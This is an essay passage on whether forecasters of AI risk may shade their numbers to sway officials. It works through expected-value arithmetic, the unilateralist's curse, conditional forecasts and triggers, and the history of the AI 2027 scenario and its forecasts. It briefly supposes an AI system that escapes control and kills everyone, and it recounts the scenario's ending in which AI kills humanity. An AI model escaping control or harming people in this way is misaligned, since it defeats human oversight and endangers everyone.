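The gain of 1 must count only what shading adds to an honest forecast. If an honest figure would have persuaded the minister half the time, shading gains only 0.5 on average, so the chance of exposure has to be below 1/21.

A forecaster may also count only the harm that exposure would do to her and her cause, much as an AI company may ignore the public's share of the harm from a disaster. Suppose 8 of the 10 units of harm fall on honest forecasters who lose their audience because of her. If she leaves out those 8 units, shading her forecast looks worthwhile whenever the chance of exposure is below 1/3. At a 20% chance, she expects a net gain of 0.4 for herself and her cause, but the expected result for everyone together is a loss of 1.2.

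These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much harm would follow if a biased AI forecast were exposed. But the calculation shows how confident she has to be that no colleague will talk and no private message will leak.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if each forecaster rarely misjudges when to shade, a group of them will do so much more often. Suppose 20 forecasters all consider exaggerating, it would do more harm than good, and each independently has a 5% chance of concluding otherwise. The chance that at least one does is

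1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises whenever any member of a group can act alone and the effects fall on everyone. Even if all 20 are careful and well-meaning, the one who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the benefits.

They recommend that people in this situation act as the group would, for example by following a majority vote. If 11 of the 20 had to agree and their errors were independent, the chance of a wrong decision would be less than one in a billion. But forecasters who read the same work and attend the same meetings will often make the same mistake, so the real chance would be much higher.

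Putting a forecaster's plan to a vote would let others check it, but would also make it harder to keep secret. If each of the 20 had only a 1% chance of revealing that the group had discussed misleading the public, the chance of exposure would be 18%, twice the 9% at which shading stops being worthwhile.

### When the stakes are extinction

The calculation seems to change if a shaded forecast could save humanity, since the gain may then dwarf any loss of reputation.

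| Gain if shading works | Cost if people discover it | Shading pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.999% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 9% |

In the second and third rows, the gain grows while the loss from exposure stays at 10, so she should shade her forecast even if she will probably be caught. But if the danger is extinction, exposure may do far more harm than damaging her reputation, because governments may ignore later warnings about it. Suppose a successful exaggeration lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and exposure raises it by 1 point. Each point represents an enormous number of lives, but that number multiplies the gain and the loss equally, so the limit on the chance of exposure is still 1/11, as in the last row.

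The threat of extinction therefore defeats the objection only when the harm from being found out doesn't grow with the stakes. Imagine an official has one hour to decide whether to shut down an AI system that has escaped control. He ignores any risk below 30%, and the forecaster believes the risk is 10% but has no time to reason with him, so she exaggerates it. If the system kills everyone, nobody will be left to distrust her, and if he stops it, her lost credibility will matter much less than the lives saved. Many people who condemn lying would forgive her. Bok herself accepted some lies in sudden emergencies, when a life is at stake and nothing else will work, but warned against extending the excuse to dangers that last for years. Governments will probably make many decisions about AI over many years, and will need forecasts they can believe for each one.

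Anyone can also appeal to the risk of extinction to justify a biased forecast. A forecaster who overestimates the danger will overestimate the good her exaggeration can do, so the people with the least accurate beliefs may feel most entitled to bias their forecasts. An optimist can argue similarly that AI would cure most diseases, or protect humanity from some other catastrophe, and that fear will delay these benefits.

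Suppose the first forecaster believes the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% but says 30%, hoping to save humanity. The optimist believes it is 8% but says 1%, hoping to save the patients who would die waiting for cures. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 5%, both real estimates support it. But the minister hears only 30% and 1%, so he may conclude that nobody knows anything about the risk and do nothing.

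## Can an honest forecast have the same effect?

A forecaster who wants a minister to act may not need a false number if she can present what she believes in a form he can use. The scenario *AI 2027*, the best-known attempt to do this for AI, reached a huge audience, but many people missed what its authors had said about the date.

### Conditional forecasts

Officials have often made little use of forecasts. Sarma and colleagues think one reason is that officials can rarely learn from a forecast whether anything they do would matter. A minister who hears that a catastrophe has a 20% chance can't tell whether a new law would halve that chance or leave it unchanged. The researchers recommend conditional questions instead, such as how more investment or a treaty would change the expected date of AGI.

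Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a catastrophe is 40% if governments do nothing and 10% if they require certain safeguards. Giving the minister both figures is more useful than giving him either alone. By the cost-loss model, the safeguards are worth having if they cost less than 30% of the loss.

She should also say how likely she thinks governments are to act. If she puts that at two thirds, her overall forecast is

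1/3 × 40% + 2/3 × 10% = 20%.

If she publishes only the 40%, newspapers may report it as what she expects. Publishing all three figures together makes that mistake harder.

Another difficulty is that "if" can mean two things. Suppose governments mostly pass a safety law when accidents have already shown that AI is dangerous:

| | Share of possible futures | Chance that the law passes | Risk with the law | Risk without it |
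|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early accidents | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| No early accidents | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |

The law halves the risk in both rows. But the risk is 27.5% across the futures in which it passes and 15% across those in which it doesn't, so an opponent could truthfully say that catastrophe is almost twice as likely if the law passes. The forecaster therefore has to say whether she means "if we learn that the law has passed" or "if we pass it and nothing else changes".

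A dishonest forecaster who makes conditional forecasts can still exaggerate the consequences of the path she expects the government to reject, as the model of the Brexit forecasts predicts.

### Agreed triggers

A minister who doubts a forecast may still agree in advance on what would persuade him to act. Suppose he expects AGI in 2050 and his adviser expects it in 2028. They can both sign a plan to impose safety rules once AI systems can complete weeks-long software projects on their own. Although he expects that to be far off and she expects it soon, she gets his commitment without having to change his forecast.

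Sarma and colleagues suggest waiting for different evidence in different areas. Help for workers can follow changes in the labour market, but safety measures should depend on what AI systems can do and whether that makes existing dangers worse. If AGI could arrive in the late 2020s, reviewing the evidence once a year would be too slow. They think the most important sign of rapid progress is how much AI speeds up AI research, but AI companies are best placed to measure this and may not want to share the results.

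A 2026 dispute at Anthropic illustrates the problem. The company had set itself a threshold, which Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic planned to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development. In August, it said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold and invited METR to check.

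Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. In November they estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Their best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said "it’s hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, which McCandlish said could help competitors.

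The threshold was easy to state but hard to measure, since METR's range runs from well below it to well above it. A company that doesn't want to respond to a trigger can dispute the measurement, and a campaigner who wants a response can announce too early that the company has reached the threshold. A trigger works best if outsiders can measure it themselves and publish their evidence.

### Labelled scenarios

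A scenario can make a danger vivid without changing anyone's estimate of how likely it is. But adding details makes a story more convincing even though it makes the story less likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the story has only about an 11% chance of coming true.

The writer can guard against this by publishing her full forecast beside the story. She might say that the story is set in 2027, but that she sees a 20% chance of events moving that fast, a 50% chance of AGI by 2031 and a 25% chance of AGI after 2040. Readers could then prepare for the scenario without assuming she expects it.

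*AI 2027* (2025), which former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo wrote with Alexander and three others, is the most influential AI scenario so far. Eli Lifland, another of the writers, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they hadn't found a good scenario that followed events all the way through. In theirs, AI systems automate programming and then AI research during 2027, with each generation building a more intelligent successor. The scenario has two endings, one in which people slow AI development and another in which they race ahead and AI kills everyone.

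The writers called the scenario their "best guess" and said they were aiming for accuracy, not recommending anything. By their count, almost a million people visited the website within weeks. Vice President J.D. Vance seemed to refer to the scenario in an interview that May, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of a Guardian article.

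### Why the scenario was set in 2027

When the team began the first draft of *AI 2027* in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027. When they published it in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

Alexander disclosed the change in Kokotajlo's median when he announced the scenario in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that the team had kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". He said other members expected slower progress, and suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a 20% chance that events would move at least that fast.

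Lifland later gave more reasons for the date in a forum discussion. The draft was almost finished, and the team wanted the scenario to represent Kokotajlo's view rather than a compromise. Lifland thought he had also given some weight to telling people that things could change very soon, but he wasn't sure this had affected the decision. He said the team hadn't explicitly chosen the date to help the story spread.

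The effort of rewriting the draft would have been a reason to keep 2027 even if nobody acted on the forecast. Wanting to tell people that things could change soon is closer to shading, because it concerns the effect on the audience, but Lifland's account suggests this was at most a minor reason.

A participant in the discussion still found the choice somewhat disingenuous and thought 2029 or 2030 would have been fairer. Lifland replied that a writer can reasonably use the mode if it falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles of her forecast and she is open about using it.

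He is right that a labelled mode is honest, but the team could have labelled it better. They stressed uncertainty in several places in the scenario and published forecasts from several people on its research pages. But they didn't add the home page note explaining that 2027 was the mode, and that the medians were later, until November 2025. Until then, someone who read only the title and the words "best guess" could easily have concluded that the whole team expected AGI in 2027. The AI Futures Project admits that it hadn't reported the old medians "very prominently".

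### The model behind the date

The team also published a computer model to support its dates. A computational physicist who examined the code in 2025 found serious problems.

The model used METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system can complete with a given rate of success. The forecasters started with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and assumed that it would take 4.5 months to double. They gave about a 40% chance to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for an unlimited number of doublings is then

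4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

On this curve, AI systems can complete tasks of any length within 45 months, however short the tasks they start with. When someone changed the starting task length from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second, the model still gave 2026 as the most likely date for superhuman programmers. The physicist also objected that the forecasters had chosen the 10% without explaining why or allowing for uncertainty about it, and that a graph they had publicised didn't match their model.

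Kokotajlo and Lifland thanked the physicist, paid a $500 reward for finding the errors and dropped one of their arguments. They said the mistakes came from a lack of polish, not malice. They still defended a curve that gets steeper, arguing that an AI system that can do a 100-year task probably needs to learn little more to do a 1,000-year one, whereas going from one day to ten may require many new skills. In their updated model, the median dates for superhuman programmers were 2029 and 2030, with a roughly 25% to 40% chance of their arriving by the end of 2027. They considered it the best model available and challenged others to build a better one.

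The physicist said that a model shouldn't guide people's lives just because there is no better one. Others replied that people who ignore the forecast also rely on a model, usually an unstated one in which little changes. This reply is fair, but it supports preparing for early AGI rather than believing this particular curve.

The errors seem to have been honest mistakes, but Lifland said he was reluctant to add a prominent warning that the forecast depended on intuitive guesses, because people might then dismiss it as useless. He suspected he was rationalising. Leaving out a caveat because of how readers will react is a mild way of slanting a forecast, even if the forecaster believes every number. Still, he volunteered this reason in public, which someone trying to mislead people would be unlikely to do.

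### Attention and credibility

One reader, dissatisfied with the team's reply, conceded that the forecast had at least turned out to be good propaganda, though its marketing seemed somewhat misleading. Another answered that propaganda is wrong even for an important cause, and that someone with real reasons to expect an event shouldn't need to mislead anyone about it. The first reader then said they had put the point badly.

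A more experienced critic, whom the team had interviewed for advice early in the project, said the title gave up credibility in 2027 for attention in 2025, and that some of the harm would fall on more cooperative people. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed the title if the critic had complained before publication. Kokotajlo's first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like", but in hindsight he preferred "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which has no date.

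Other commenters defended the title. One doubted that any other title would have attracted as much attention. Another thought that nobody would mind the date if AI had clearly transformed the world by the end of 2027, and that "AI 2029" would have fared no better if it hadn't. Nobody can test either claim, because the team published the scenario under only one title.

Its credibility suffered sooner than the critic had predicted. In December 2025 the team released a new model that predicted full automation of programming three to five years later than the old one had (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). Qubit ran an article titled *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), Hungarian for "AI isn't developing fast enough, the end of the world has to be postponed". Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, reported that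 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry that he had been misled. Marcus had earlier called such scenarios "practically marketing materials for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic".

The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared the old mode with new medians, which made the change look larger. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The newspapers had also presented dates based on Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. But the press wasn't entirely to blame, since the article that Antena 3 summarised did say that 2027 had been the "most likely" date and that other members of the team had expected a later date.

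### How the forecast has fared

The project has published a history of both men's median dates for AGI. The earliest figures are rough reconstructions from other things they said at the time.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
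| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's first months with what happened. They found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. AI's time horizon grew about as fast as the model had predicted, but only 66% as fast as the mistaken graph had shown.

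The two men were grading their own work, so readers have reason to be wary. But they chose a method that gave them a lower score, averaging over categories of predictions to get 65% when averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%.

Their forecasts then began to move earlier again. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made another small change in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and admitted that their method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what time horizon an AI system would need to replace programmers, or whether any would be enough.

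METR's report on Anthropic produced the largest change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was now speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, which put it five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4%. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher, good enough to replace a company's human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of this before 2029 at only 50%.

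Other people who follow AI closely are less certain. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's tests measure well-defined tasks, while data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing far worse on the messy work of real research. According to Naam, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* implied. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which studied a different company, but it is a good reason not to extrapolate too confidently from test scores.

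### Forecasting and campaigning

The November update also called for companies to pause or at least substantially slow AI development, and for governments to reach an international agreement. Someone who doubts the forecast may suspect that the team chose it to support these proposals.

Lifland and colleagues made their forecast easy to separate from their policy recommendation. The forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, and they argue for a pause on the condition that superhuman researchers are coming in 2027. A reader who thinks a pause would only help China can accept the forecast and still reject the policy, while one who expects AGI in 2040 might support a pause for other reasons.

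The AI Futures Project separated recommendation from forecast more clearly earlier in 2026, when it published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and called it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. But the title again pairs "AI" with a year, so someone who saw only the two titles might think the team had moved its forecast from 2027 to 2040.

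### Slower forecasts

Forecasters who expected slower progress have made large errors too. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date for machines outperforming humans at every task that was 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Their median date for the full automation of labour was 48 years earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of AI experts, said in 2026 that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Lifland said in 2022 that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

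Forecasters have sometimes overestimated AI progress, though. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that people surveyed about 2025 expected AI to reach 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. The same people expected AI companies to earn only about half of what the companies actually earned.

A late date is no more likely to be honest than an early one. Marcus wrote that AGI "is NOT in fact coming in Trump’s second term", which ends in January 2029. In the same post he said only that it "probably" wouldn't arrive this decade. If he thought there was a small chance of AGI by 2029 and left it out to calm people, he biased his forecast as much as someone who presents a small chance as a certainty. The post doesn't show whether he did, because people often write "not" when they mean "very unlikely".

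### What one outcome can show

The date when a superhuman AI researcher arrives will not show whether *AI 2027* reported what its authors believed. Many people will say the forecast was right if one arrives in 2027 and wrong if none arrives until 2031, even though 2031 was Lifland's median for AGI when he helped write it.

Suppose three people forecast whether such a researcher will arrive in 2027, and someone grades them with the Brier score:

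| Believes | Says | Penalty if it arrives | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The exaggerator in the middle row gets exactly the same score as the sincere forecaster below her, whatever happens.

The outcome does provide some evidence about which number was better. Someone who began by thinking 20% and 60% equally credible should put the chance that 60% was right at 75% if the researcher arrives, and at 33% if it doesn't. But while a hundred outcomes could show that a forecaster's figures were too high, they couldn't show that she knew it.

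Detailed scenarios help a little because they contain many predictions that people can check early. But most of the predictions in *AI 2027* depend on one assumption about how fast AI improves. If it is wrong, dozens will fail together, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts.

### Checks for shading

Readers can't tell from outcomes what a forecaster believed, so they have to look at how she behaves. They can start by asking whether she would publish her reasons for choosing the number. Someone who says 30% because 10% wouldn't get the minister's attention can't publish that reason without weakening the forecast's effect, so she has to invent another. The *AI 2027* team published its code, paid people who found mistakes in it and admitted that changing the date would have been annoying. This is good evidence of sincerity, although publishing a complicated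 model can also make a guess look more scientific than it is.

Another check on a forecaster's honesty is whether she would bet on her forecast. In a forum discussion of *AI 2027*, a participant offered to bet up to $10,000 against early AGI. Bets on catastrophe are awkward because nobody can collect afterwards, but the sceptic can pay first. Suppose he gives the forecaster $10,000 now, and she repays $12,000 in five years if there has been no catastrophe. Ignoring interest, if she believes the risk is 20%, she expects to repay $9,600 and should accept. If she says 20% but believes 10%, she expects to repay $10,800 and should refuse.

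In practice, refusing the bet is weak evidence that a forecaster is insincere. The person who offered it acknowledged that a bank might lend on better terms. At 3% interest, a forecaster would owe the bank about $11,600 after five years, so even a sincere one might prefer the loan. And a campaigner who expects to lose $800 might accept the bet for the publicity. Bets on nearer events, such as a test score next June, avoid most of these problems.

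The most revealing test of a forecaster's honesty is whether she revises her forecast when doing so hurts her cause. An honest forecaster can't expect her probability for a fixed event, such as AGI before 2030, to rise over the next year, because if she did, she should raise it now. Large revisions that always favour the same policy are therefore suspicious, though one such sequence could be due to chance.

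Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their dates in both directions. In 2025 they moved them later, although this made their warnings less urgent and let critics mock them. That is stronger evidence of sincerity than their November 2026 revision, which supports the pause they want and relies on a report whose most important evidence outsiders cannot check. If better data in 2027 show that METR overestimated the acceleration, readers can see whether the two men move their dates later again as openly as they did before. Readers can also see whether Marcus and Naam move theirs earlier if the data confirm METR's estimate.
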